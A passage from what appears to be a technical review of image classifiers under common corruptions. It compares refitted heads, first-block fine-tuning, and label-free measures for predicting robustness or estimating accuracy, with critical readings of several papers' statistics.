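Uneven classes within a batch also cause difficulty. If a batch contains only frogs, its mean includes the features frogs share, and subtracting that mean removes evidence that they are frogs. Schneider and colleagues therefore advise shuffling the test images, but a system that classifies camera images as they arrive cannot do this.

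Networks without batch normalisation have no stored batch statistics to replace. Most vision transformers use layer normalisation, which computes its statistics separately for each image, so *Tempora* (2026) leaves batch-normalisation correction out of its transformer tests. Corruption still affects such networks. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with group normalisation, which also works on single images, and got an mCE of 72.4, better than the uncorrected batch-normalised network (76.7) but much worse than the corrected one (62.2). They suggest that the same shift occurs in these networks but is absorbed by the weights, which makes it harder to undo.

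Recent methods for these networks usually train the scales and offsets in the normalisation layers. *MoETTA* (2025) trains several alternative sets of them in a transformer to handle mixed corruptions. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) and *Sparse MLLM Anchors, Dense Adaptation* (2026) handle images that arrive one at a time. The latter also uses two other frozen models, CLIP and a small vision-language model. Its gains may come from those models, so they are weak evidence of what the adapted network's own features had retained.

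### Refitted heads on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C

Test-time adaptation changes the features and the predictions together, so it can't isolate the error that comes from the deployed head. Measuring that error requires freezing the features and fitting a new head, and few papers report this for corruption benchmarks. The most direct figures come from Uselis and Oh's probes. Comparable figures for ImageNet-C are hard to find.

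Their wider study covers nine datasets, most with other changes, such as unusual backgrounds, rare groups of people or drawings in place of photographs. For CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, they used only severity 5 and treated each corruption separately. They trained the probes on half the corrupted images and tested them on the other half. They also used the test half to choose the probes' training settings, which probably raises all the accuracies a little.

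| Layer that the probe reads | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100-C | Transformer, CIFAR-10-C | Transformer, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth from last | 74.6% | 30.4% | 73.5% | 42.0% |
| Third from last | 75.7% | 42.7% | 75.2% | 41.8% |
| Second from last | 70.8% | 45.0% | 76.0% | 47.5% |
| Last before the head | 70.3% | 44.0% | 74.7% | 47.7% |

The bottom row gives the accuracy of a refitted head. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, this accuracy is more than five points lower than that of the probe two layers earlier, and nearly all of the drop happens across the final stage of convolutions. Since the last layer computes its output from the earlier ones, the final stage must have discarded class information or put it in a form that the probe could not use.

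Uselis and Oh tested the second possibility by replacing the linear probe with a small neural network. On the ResNet's last layer, this raised accuracy only from 70.3% to 71.0%, so most of the information the linear probe couldn't recover was probably gone. A larger network with more training images might still recover some of it.

Earlier layers aren't always better for refitting. On CIFAR-100-C, a linear probe on the fourth-from-last layer of ResNet-18 reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 44.0% on the last layer. Distinguishing 100 classes seems to need more processing than distinguishing ten, and a linear probe can do worse on an earlier layer even if that layer holds more information.

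Calculating the split also requires the deployed head's accuracy on the same images. Uselis and Oh trained another set of probes on clean images, and the last-layer probe from that set can stand in for the deployed head. On CIFAR-10-C, the best layer's probe was two to five points more accurate than the last layer's in every network they tried. The transformer's best layer reached 71%, so its last layer must have reached between 66% and 69%. The head refitted on corrupted images reached 74.7%.

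By this rough estimate, misreading accounts for 6 to 9 points of the transformer's accuracy loss at severity 5. If the model's clean accuracy is above about 84%, which is likely for CIFAR-10, a new linear head can recover less than half of the loss.

Taking the deployed accuracy from another paper would be much less reliable. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* reports accuracies of 52.6% over 14 corruptions and 67.8% over ten for unadapted ResNet-26s from different sources, both on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5. This 15-point difference is larger than the effect to be measured.

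Uselis and Oh also measured how tightly each layer groups the classes. For classes i and j, with means μ_i and μ_j, they computed

V = (variance_i + variance_j) / (2 |μ_i − μ_j|²)

and averaged it over all pairs of classes. A low V means compact, well-separated classes. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ResNet-18 had its lowest V at the last layer, yet the refitted head was less accurate there than the probe two layers earlier. Compact clusters do not guarantee that a layer has kept the most class information. Earlier layers have a lot of variation unrelated to class, which raises V, but a linear probe can learn to ignore it.

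### When a new head is nearly enough

Refitting the head works much better for some other kinds of change. *Domain-Adjusted Regression* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2022) used DomainBed, a collection of datasets that group pictures by domain, such as drawing style or camera location. Most of the differences between these domains are not common corruptions.

The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on all the domains except one and froze it. They then trained a new linear head on images from every domain, including the held-out one, and tested it on other images from that domain. The new head was about 10 to 15 percentage points more accurate than the best existing methods, which had no access to the held-out domain. It usually came close to the accuracy of a whole network trained on all the domains, though it fell about five points short on a few. Most of the recoverable loss therefore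 came from how the original head used the features.

Fine-tuning on the other domains explains this result, because it taught the network features that were also useful in the new one. A large supply of generic features does not explain it, since a head trained in the same way on a pretrained network that hadn't been fine-tuned for the task did not reliably do well.

The method in the paper's title tries to get some of this benefit without labelled pictures from the new domain. It adjusts the last layer's features separately for each training domain e:

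z_adjusted = Σ_e^(−1/2) (z − μ_e)

Here μ_e is the mean representation in that domain and Σ_e is the covariance matrix, which records the variance of each feature and how features vary together. After the adjustment, every domain has a mean of zero, and each feature has a variance of one and no correlation with the others. One linear head then learns from all the domains. For a new domain, the method averages the training domains' covariance adjustments. It does not need the new domain's mean, because training pushes the head to give all classes equal scores at each domain's mean.

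Rosenfeld and colleagues found that after they adjusted each domain's features, the best classifier heads for the different domains became much more alike. The domains had differed partly in the mean and scale of their features, and batch-normalisation correction tries to remove this kind of difference. Their method also corrects correlations between features, but it acts only on the last layer.

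A new head can work even better when the images are undamaged and the old head relies on the wrong evidence. Waterbirds is a dataset of land and water birds in which the background usually matches the bird. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), one network classified only 24.1% of images correctly in its worst group. Retraining its last layer on balanced data raised this to 88%. The network had learned to represent the bird, but its head gave too much weight to the background. Noise and blur change the features themselves, which leaves less useful information for a new head.

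### Repairing the first block instead of the head

For common corruptions, the strongest evidence against relying on a new head comes from *Surgical Fine-Tuning*, which found that retraining only the first block could beat retraining the whole network. In *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017) had earlier fine-tuned only the first few layers on noisy or blurred images as a less compute-intensive alternative to retraining everything.

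In the later study, Yoonho Lee, Annie Chen and colleagues took a network trained on clean images and retrained one block at a time, or only the head, on a small set of labelled corrupted images. They left the rest of the network frozen. The results below are for severity 5. Retraining the first block worked best on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Labelled corrupted images | No retraining | Whole network | Best single block |
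|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-26 | 1,000 | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% |

A ResNet-50 of this kind gets about 76% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, so it loses about 58 points at severity 5. Retraining the first block with only five labelled images per class recovers 33 of those points. At least that much of the loss therefore came from how the network processed the images, rather than from information missing from the pixels.

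On CIFAR-10-C, the 82.8% is also well above the 70.3% that Uselis and Oh got by refitting ResNet-18's head, even though they had more labelled images. The comparison is rough because the networks and sets of corruptions differ, but it suggests that corrupted images hold a good deal of class information that a linear classifier can't recover from the last layer.

A simple proof in the same paper shows how a frozen first layer can cause this. Suppose every filter in the first layer gives a positive total on every clean image. Inverting the images, so that each input value x becomes −x, makes every total negative, and the ReLU sets them all to zero. All images then have the same representation, and no head can tell them apart. Flipping the sign of the first layer's weights would restore the original features exactly. Milder corruptions can have a similar effect. For example, lost contrast can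 leave the response to an edge just below zero.

An experiment on damaged weights supports the same point with trained networks. The researchers added noise to the weights in one part of a ResNet-26, left the CIFAR-10 images clean, and then retrained either the damaged part or only the head.

| Damaged part | Accuracy after retraining the damaged part | Accuracy after retraining only the head |
|---|---|---|
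| First block | 92.5% | 33.7% |
| Second block | 92.6% | 34.8% |
| Third block | 92.1% | 62.0% |
| Head | 91.8% | 91.8% |

The pixels contain all their original information in every row, but a refitted head recovers little when the damage is near the input. A poor result from a refitted head is therefore weak evidence that the image has lost the information.

Adaptation without labels follows the same pattern. The researchers used MEMO, which makes several altered copies of each test image and trains the network to give the same confident answer for all of them. They let the changes to the network accumulate from image to image.

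| Part that MEMO trains | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% | 46.5% |
| Head only | 67.8% | 46.5% |
| First block (on CIFAR-10-C, with the layer before it) | 75.3% | 49.0% |
| Whole network | 69.7% | 1.8% |

Training only the head with MEMO gave no gain, though refitting it with labels might still help. MEMO rewards confidence and consistency, and a head can become more confident without improving its decision boundaries. Training the whole network on ImageNet-C made its accuracy collapse, because each update relied on predictions that earlier updates had already distorted. Updating only the first block prevented this and still gave a gain of 2.5 points.

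## Whether representation measures predict robustness

A measure of the hidden layers would be most useful if developers could use it to spot a fragile network without labelling any corrupted images. Researchers have tested such measures on three tasks:

- Ranking networks from clean images alone. A developer computes a score from each network's clean representations and keeps the network with the best score.
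- Estimating accuracy on unlabelled corrupted images. The developer already has a network and pictures from, say, a dirty camera, but nobody has labelled the pictures.
- Adding to clean accuracy and confidence. Both are easy to obtain, so a score from the hidden layers is worth computing only if it improves on them.

Athreya and Rosen's per-class purity helps with none of these, because computing it takes the true labels of the corrupted images.

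### Clean accuracy as the baseline

When researchers plot many networks' accuracy on familiar images against their accuracy on a different kind of image, the points often lie close to a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes this pattern and reports that the fit varies with the corruption, and that for many corruptions it is closer on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C. Where the fit is close, clean accuracy already predicts accuracy on corrupted images well, so other measures can add little.

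The line can also slope downward. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the digit, with some of the training labels wrong. Among networks that had memorised the wrong labels, higher accuracy on familiar images went with lower accuracy on images where colour was less informative. The usual trend returned when the labels were correct or training stopped early. This shows that the baseline depends on how the networks were trained, although the shift tested here is not a common corruption.

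A partial correlation tests whether a score adds anything to clean accuracy. It is the correlation between the score and corrupted accuracy after removing the part of each that clean accuracy predicts:

r_partial = (r_sc − r_sa r_ca) / √((1 − r_sa²)(1 − r_ca²))

Here r_sc is the score's correlation with corrupted accuracy, r_sa is its correlation with clean accuracy, and r_ca is the correlation between the two accuracies. Suppose r_ca is 0.94 and two scores have the same r_sc.

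| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with corrupted accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Correlation with clean accuracy | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Partial correlation | 0.01 | 0.86 |

Scores A and B have identical raw correlations with corrupted accuracy. Once clean accuracy is known, score B still improves the prediction of corrupted accuracy a great deal, while score A adds nothing because it is a noisy copy of clean accuracy.

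### Neighbour graphs across training checkpoints

The strongest claim for clean representations comes from Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. Their method, TorRicc, looks at how the images of each class connect to one another:

1. It rescales the representations of clean CIFAR-10 images to length 1. It then joins two images of the same class if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. The joining edge has weight w_ij = exp(−|z_i − z_j|² / (σ_i σ_j)), where σ_i is the distance from image i to its k-th neighbour.
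2. It computes the spectral complexity of the graph, τ = Σ ln λ, over the nonzero eigenvalues λ of the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). W is the table of edge weights and D holds each image's total weight. Complexity is high when many alternative routes connect the images.
3. It computes the curvature of each edge, κ = 1 − W₁(μ_u, μ_v) / d(u, v). Here μ_u spreads one unit of mass over the neighbours of image u, W₁ is the least work needed to turn μ_u into μ_v, and d is the distance between the two images along the graph. Curvature is high when joined images have overlapping neighbourhoods.
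4. It averages both quantities over the classes.

Hazratian and Zia expected robust networks to have low complexity and high curvature. They saved a ResNet-18 at intervals during training and computed the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on shifted test images. They also report a p-value for each correlation, and the last column gives the number of checkpoints that the correlation and p-value imply under the standard formula.

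| Measure on clean images | Correlation with shifted accuracy | Checkpoints implied by the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anisotropy (how unevenly the representations spread over directions) | +0.93 | about 33 |
| Feature norm (length of the representations) | −0.91 | about 40 |
| Spectral complexity | −0.88 | about 45 |
| Heat trace (another summary of the eigenvalues) | +0.84 | about 20 |
| Persistent homology (how long clusters stay separate) | −0.70 | about 20 |
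| Curvature | +0.68 | about 20 |
| CKA | +0.11 | about 130 |

Two simple measures did at least as well as spectral complexity, and neither needs a graph. CKA did badly, but that result is hard to interpret because Hazratian and Zia don't say which two sets of representations they compared, and CKA has known faults.

If every measure used the same checkpoints, the implied numbers of checkpoints should match. In a second test by Hazratian and Zia, on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, all five p-values fit exactly 20 checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints, a correlation of −0.88 would have a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ instead of the reported 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such a correlation would still be very unlikely to arise by chance, so the discrepancy casts doubt on the calculations more than on the existence of a correlation.

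The complexity values don't fit the formula either. The eigenvalues of a normalised Laplacian average at most 1, so the sum of their logarithms cannot exceed the number of separate pieces in the graph. The reported complexity with 15 neighbours is 1,002, which would require the graph of an average class to have over a thousand separate pieces. Linking each image to 15 neighbours should leave far fewer. Hazratian and Zia may have used a different matrix from the one they describe.

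A more basic problem is that the checkpoints all come from different stages of training. As a network learns, its accuracy on clean and shifted images rises, and many properties of its representations also change steadily. Any two quantities that change steadily over training will have a high rank correlation, even if they are unrelated. The epoch number might have predicted robustness as well as any measure in the table. Hazratian and Zia do not report a correlation for epoch or clean accuracy, or a partial correlation that controls for either.

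In control experiments, they shuffled the labels or features, or rewired the graph's edges, and the correlations collapsed or changed sign. This shows that the measures depend on how the images of a class are arranged. But training progress could still explain the correlations, because shuffling would also destroy an arrangement that merely becomes tidier as training goes on.

The correlations for complexity and curvature grew stronger with severity on CIFAR-10-C, which Hazratian and Zia take as a sign that the measures reflect robustness. But training progress could produce the same pattern if harsh corruption widens the accuracy gap between early and late checkpoints. It is also unclear whether the correlations in the table involve corrupted images, because the accompanying plot for complexity uses CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

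The practical test was to choose a checkpoint without labelled shifted images. The best checkpoint, with 89.8% accuracy, was from epoch 199, the end of training. Selecting by complexity led to this checkpoint, but so would the common practice of keeping the last one. Selecting by curvature led to epoch 60, with 71.3% accuracy, and selecting by a score that combined the two measures led to epoch 160, with 86.3%.

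On corrupted Tiny ImageNet, the best checkpoint came from epoch 40, so the last one was not always best. All the selected checkpoints came within 0.6 points of its 33.0% accuracy, though this means little without knowing how much accuracy varied across all the checkpoints. The two tests also contradict each other on complexity. Hazratian and Zia used the same checkpoints for both and computed every measure from clean CIFAR-10 images, so each measure should select the same checkpoint both times. Curvature did, but complexity selected epoch 199 in one test and epoch 20 in the other.

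### Comparing finished networks

Hazratian and Zia designed their combined score for checkpoints from a single training run, not for unrelated networks. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained networks. They trained five kinds of architecture on CIFAR-10 with many training settings, which produced networks with nearly the same clean accuracy. They then tested how well each network's features separated classes it had never seen, such as those in CIFAR-100.

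Their measures come from a theory of how easily a linear classifier can separate groups of points. It considers the smallest number of random directions, N_crit, that keeps the classes separable at least half the time:

N_crit = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + R⁻²))

P is the number of classes, D is the effective dimension of each class's cloud of points, R is the size of the cloud, and Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1. D, R and Ψ all give extra weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. A low D makes the training classes easier to separate, but networks with low D and low Ψ did worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that such networks have specialised too much in their training classes. These measures predicted performance on new classes far better than clean accuracy did.

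They found the same pattern in 20 ImageNet architectures, each available with an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights always had higher clean accuracy. Where the older weights had higher D and Ψ, they also did better on new datasets.

A measure that predicts how well a network separates new classes may not predict how well it copes with common corruptions. Separating new classes may require distinctions that the network didn't need to preserve during training, whereas classifying a corrupted image of a frog still means telling it apart from the same nine other classes.

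Raju ran the most careful test on corruptions, using a measure called Shesha. It randomly splits a representation's features into two halves and uses each half to compute the distances between all pairs of images. Shesha is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, averaged over 30 splits.

Raju computed Shesha on clean images for 170 pretrained networks and compared it with how much each network's LogME dropped under 19 corruptions at severity 5. LogME estimates how well a linear classifier fitted to a network's features would do. A network with a high LogME on clean images can drop further, so Raju controlled for clean-image LogME with a partial correlation. If networks with higher Shesha were more robust, the partial correlation between Shesha and the drop would be negative.

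| Benchmark | Partial correlation with the drop in LogME | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | +0.26 | +0.08 to +0.43 |
| CIFAR-100-C | −0.03 | −0.20 to +0.27 |

On CIFAR-10-C, networks with higher Shesha lost slightly more, and on CIFAR-100-C there was no clear relationship. Raju concludes that there is no consistent association. The test used LogME, which is closer to the accuracy of a refitted head than to that of the original head, so it doesn't show whether Shesha predicts how often the original head misclassifies images.

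On clean CIFAR-10 images, the DINOv2 family of networks ranked last of 36 families in Shesha but second in LogME, so networks with low Shesha scores can still be useful.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled corrupted images

Accuracy is much easier to predict when the corrupted images themselves are available. The usual method is to compute a score for one network on many labelled corrupted test sets and fit a line relating the score to accuracy. The line then converts the score on an unlabelled set into an accuracy estimate.

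The Dispersion Score, from Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, measures how far apart the classes lie in the last layer before the head. It first groups the corrupted images by the class that the network predicts for them. For k classes, it is

S = ln( Σ m_j |μ_j − μ|² / (k − 1) )

where m_j is the number of images in group j, μ_j is their mean representation, and μ is the mean over all the images.

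Suppose a network with one feature labels 100 images as frogs or trucks.

| Predicted frogs and trucks | Group means | Sum | Dispersion Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | −1 and 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 50 and 50 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 25 | 3.2 |
| 90 and 10 | −1 and 1 | 36 | 3.6 |

The Dispersion Score falls when the groups move closer together, and also when the network gives most images the same label. The second effect depends on the predictions, so the score only partly measures representation structure. The score also rises with the number of images, because the sum is not divided by that number, so test sets need to be the same size for their scores to be compared.

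Xie and colleagues tested three ResNets on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and corrupted Tiny ImageNet. They compared their score with several others:

- Average confidence is the mean probability that the network gives to its top class.
- Thresholded confidence (ATC) is the share of images whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on clean images.
- The Fréchet distance measures how far the corrupted images' features as a whole have moved from those of the training images.

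In the table, the first figure is R², the share of the variation in error that a straight line explains, and the second is the rank correlation. Both are averages over the three networks.

| Score | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion Score | 0.972 / 0.990 | 0.962 / 0.988 | 0.970 / 0.987 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.874 / 0.970 | 0.864 / 0.976 | 0.847 / 0.976 |
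| Average confidence | 0.916 / 0.991 | 0.936 / 0.987 | 0.727 / 0.920 |
| Thresholded confidence | 0.926 / 0.991 | 0.946 / 0.988 | 0.693 / 0.921 |

The Dispersion Score has the highest R² on all three datasets. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, though, confidence ranks the corrupted sets just as well. The Dispersion Score has a higher R² there because its relationship with error is closer to a straight line, and fitting a curve to confidence might remove much of this advantage.

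On Tiny ImageNet the advantage extends to the ranking, but the figures for the competing methods look unreliable. The published results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are identical to three decimal places for both confidence scores, and nearly identical for three other methods. Two different networks are very unlikely to produce such similar results, so one set of figures may have been copied from the other.

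A classifier's errors depend less on how far its hidden-layer representations move than on whether the classes stay separated. Two sets of corrupted CIFAR-10 images had almost the same Fréchet distance from the training images (223.4 and 224.0), but a ResNet-50 labelled 61% of one correctly and 47% of the other. Xie and colleagues also found that how tightly each group clustered was largely unrelated to error, even though tight clusters are often taken as a sign of good features.

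One competing method, ProjNorm, retrains the network on the corrupted images, using the network's own predictions as labels, and measures how far the weights move. Its R² was lower than the Dispersion Score's on CIFAR-10-C (0.947), higher on CIFAR-100-C (0.985) and about the same on Tiny ImageNet (0.972). ProjNorm took roughly 30 times as long to compute.

The Dispersion Score fails on adversarial images. Xie and colleagues fitted a line on CIFAR-10-C to predict error from the score, then applied it to CIFAR-10 images altered by an attack. The predictions had a mean squared error of 1.36, compared with 0.93 for average confidence and 0.85 for ProjNorm. An attack moves images into the wrong class's group and pushes the groups further apart, so the score rises as accuracy falls. Grouping the images by their true labels and rescaling the features reduced the mean squared error to 0.48. With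 common corruptions, using true labels made almost no difference.

### Estimating accuracy from outputs alone

Confidence captures only part of the information in a network's outputs. Geirhos and colleagues had found that AlexNet labelled nearly every noisy picture "bottle", and a network can do this with high confidence. *Confidence and Dispersity Speak* (Deng, Suh and colleagues, 2023) therefore also measured how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. In four ImageNet networks, this evenness alone had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy across the corrupted sets of ImageNet-C.

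They combined evenness and confidence in a single number. They put the predicted probabilities in a table P, with n rows for the images and k columns for the classes, and computed its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Dividing by the largest possible value gives

score = (sum of singular values of P) / √(min(n, k) × n)

With 100 images and two classes, the score is 1 if the network is certain about every image and labels half of them frogs. It is 0.71 if the network is certain that every image is a frog, and 0.5 if the network gives every image a 50% chance of being a frog. Average confidence would be 100% in the first two cases, so it could not distinguish them.

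| Images | Average confidence, R² | Thresholded confidence, R² | Nuclear norm, R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, six networks | 0.911 | 0.924 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10-C, three networks | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.990 |
| Corrupted CUB birds, three networks | 0.677 | 0.727 | 0.989 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the nuclear norm has a reported fit to accuracy of 0.990, against 0.972 for the Dispersion Score, without using the hidden layers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different networks and Deng and colleagues stretched the accuracy scale near its ends before fitting their lines. Neither paper tested the other's score. Both scores predict accuracy better than confidence does, and both fall when predictions collapse into a few classes. That shared property could explain much of the Dispersion Score's advantage over confidence, in which case the hidden layers would add little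 to a measure that uses more of the outputs than confidence does.

The lines also held for corruptions not used to fit them. Deng and colleagues made 200 new CIFAR-10 test sets, each with three randomly chosen corruptions that look different from the standard ones. For every score tested, these sets lay around the line fitted to CIFAR-10-C, though the nuclear norm gave better predictions than the other scores when classifier accuracy was low.

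The nuclear norm depends on the test set having reasonably balanced classes. It worked well when the rarest class had at least 40% as many images as the most common one, but became inaccurate at 10%, where thresholded confidence was more stable. Uneven predictions lower the nuclear norm even when they are correct, as when a camera that mostly photographs frogs produces mostly "frog" predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, the Dispersion Score kept an R² of 0.953 even when the rarest class had 1% as many images as the most common one, apparently because it weights each group by its size.

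Estimates based on confidence have continued to improve. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares estimators by how far their estimates are from the true accuracy, a stricter test than whether a line fits. On CIFAR-10 images with synthetic shifts, using the network's average confidence as the estimate gave an average error of 32.6 percentage points. Temperature scaling, which divides the class scores by a constant to make the network less overconfident, cut the error to 6.5 points. The error was 4.1 points for thresholded confidence and 2.8 for an ensemble of confidence-based estimators. An estimator based on the hidden layers would need an error below about three points to improve on these results.

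### Adding features to confidence, image by image

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tested whether the hidden layer helps in deciding which of a deployed classifier's individual predictions to trust. The test measured each image's distance from the centre of its predicted class, on the assumption that images far from the centre are more likely to be misclassified. Gogulapati tried this distance alone and in combination with confidence and entropy, the uncertainty of the predicted probabilities. Scores based on confidence worked best. The experiment used one ResNet-18, trained once on CIFAR-10.

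Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested a consistency score, which measures how well a network keeps its label and its confidence when they rotate, blur or otherwise slightly change an image. On clean images, it detected errors less well than confidence did in every family of networks. They also offer a reason why such a score might add little. They prove that a change to an image can alter its label only if

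gap ≤ √2 × |change in the class scores|

where the gap is the difference between the two highest class scores on the clean image. The gap is already visible in the outputs. Knowing whether an image's label flips can therefore help only if the scores of wrongly labelled images move further than those of correctly labelled images with the same gap. On clean test images they hardly did. At a fixed gap, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is guessing.

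The result was different when corruption made confidence misleading. Under the noise corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, Kalita and Singh's consistency score detected errors better than the gap did, and its advantage grew with the network's overconfidence. But the advantage did not extend to kinds of shift they hadn't used to fit the detector. Because their scores come from the class outputs, these results don't rule out a benefit from earlier layers. They suggest looking for one where networks are confidently wrong, as most of the satellite-image networks tested by Lehmann and colleagues were.

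### How abruptly accuracy falls

*Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) uses rate-distortion theory to study whether accuracy declines steadily or collapses. The theory describes how much information a system must transmit to keep the severity of its errors below a given level.

They used the 16-category picture task on which Geirhos and colleagues had compared people with networks. For each system and distortion, they counted how often the system mistook each category for every other. From these counts they inferred how heavily the system penalises each confusion, then plotted the information needed to reach each level of average penalty. They summarised the resulting curve by its slope, its curvature (how much the slope varies) and the area under it.

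They measured how abruptly accuracy declined by fitting a straight line to accuracy against severity and computing how far the actual accuracies lay from it. They did this for 285 combinations of system and distortion, drawn from 41 systems and 11 kinds of distortion. Area under the curve correlated negatively with abruptness (−0.41), and the correlation remained significant after they controlled for average accuracy. Slope had no independent effect. Higher curvature went with more abrupt decline under noise-like distortions, including blur, but with steadier decline under lost contrast and phase scrambling, which rearranges an image's waves.

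These results do not show that hidden layers predict robustness, because all three summaries are computed from the systems' answers. They are not forecasts either. Caglar and colleagues used the area to explain the decline in accuracy on distorted pictures, but they computed it from labelled answers to those same pictures.

The control for accuracy is also fragile. The area correlated with accuracy at 0.92 for noise-like distortions and 0.96 for the others, which leaves little independent variation. After Caglar and colleagues removed the part of the area that accuracy explains, a larger area was associated with steadier decline under noise-like distortions but more abrupt decline under the others. They attribute this reversal to the limited range of accuracies, but the reversal remains in their corrected figures.

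A separate analysis compared the average representations of the 16 categories in 15 of the networks, at up to five depths and under four kinds of distortion. After controlling for accuracy, a larger area under the curve inferred from a network's mistakes was associated with greater distances between the categories in the layer before the head (a partial correlation of 0.41). At early and middle depths there was almost no relationship. The area therefore reflects something about a network's last layers beyond accuracy.

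In the same analysis, the arrangement of categories in the last layers changed more abruptly in cases with a larger area, although accuracy declined more steadily. Caglar and colleagues suggest that well-organised categories resist damage up to a point and then change abruptly. The evidence for abrupt change is weak, because the partial correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.15 and was no longer significant when they measured abruptness without fitting a curve. They didn't test whether the arrangement itself predicts how accuracy falls.

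### Predictors, data and controls

In the table, "labelled sets for the line" means corrupted test sets with known labels, which researchers need once to turn a score into an estimate of accuracy.

| Predictor | Data needed | Control used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral complexity, Hazratian and Zia | Labelled clean images | None for clean accuracy or training time | Correlation of −0.88 across checkpoints, but feature norm and anisotropy did at least as well |
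| Effective dimension and utility, Chou and colleagues | Labelled clean images | Comparison with clean accuracy | Better than clean accuracy at predicting results on new classes, which are not a test of corruption |
| Shesha, Raju | Unlabelled clean images | Partial correlation, controlling for clean LogME | No consistent association |
| Dispersion Score, Xie and colleagues | Unlabelled corrupted images, labelled sets for the line | Comparison with confidence | R² of 0.96 to 0.97, but fails on adversarial images |
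| Nuclear norm of the outputs, Deng and colleagues | Unlabelled corrupted images, labelled sets for the line | Comparison with confidence | R² of 0.98 to 0.99, but fails when classes are very unbalanced |
| Distance from the class centre, Gogulapati | Representations, small labelled calibration set | Combination with confidence and entropy | Confidence-based scores were best |
| Consistency under small changes, Kalita and Singh | Several altered copies of each image | Comparison with confidence and with the gap between class scores | Worse than confidence on clean images, but helps under noise |
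| Area under the rate-distortion curve, Caglar and colleagues | Labelled answers on distorted images | Average accuracy | Goes with steadier decline, but is not a forecast |
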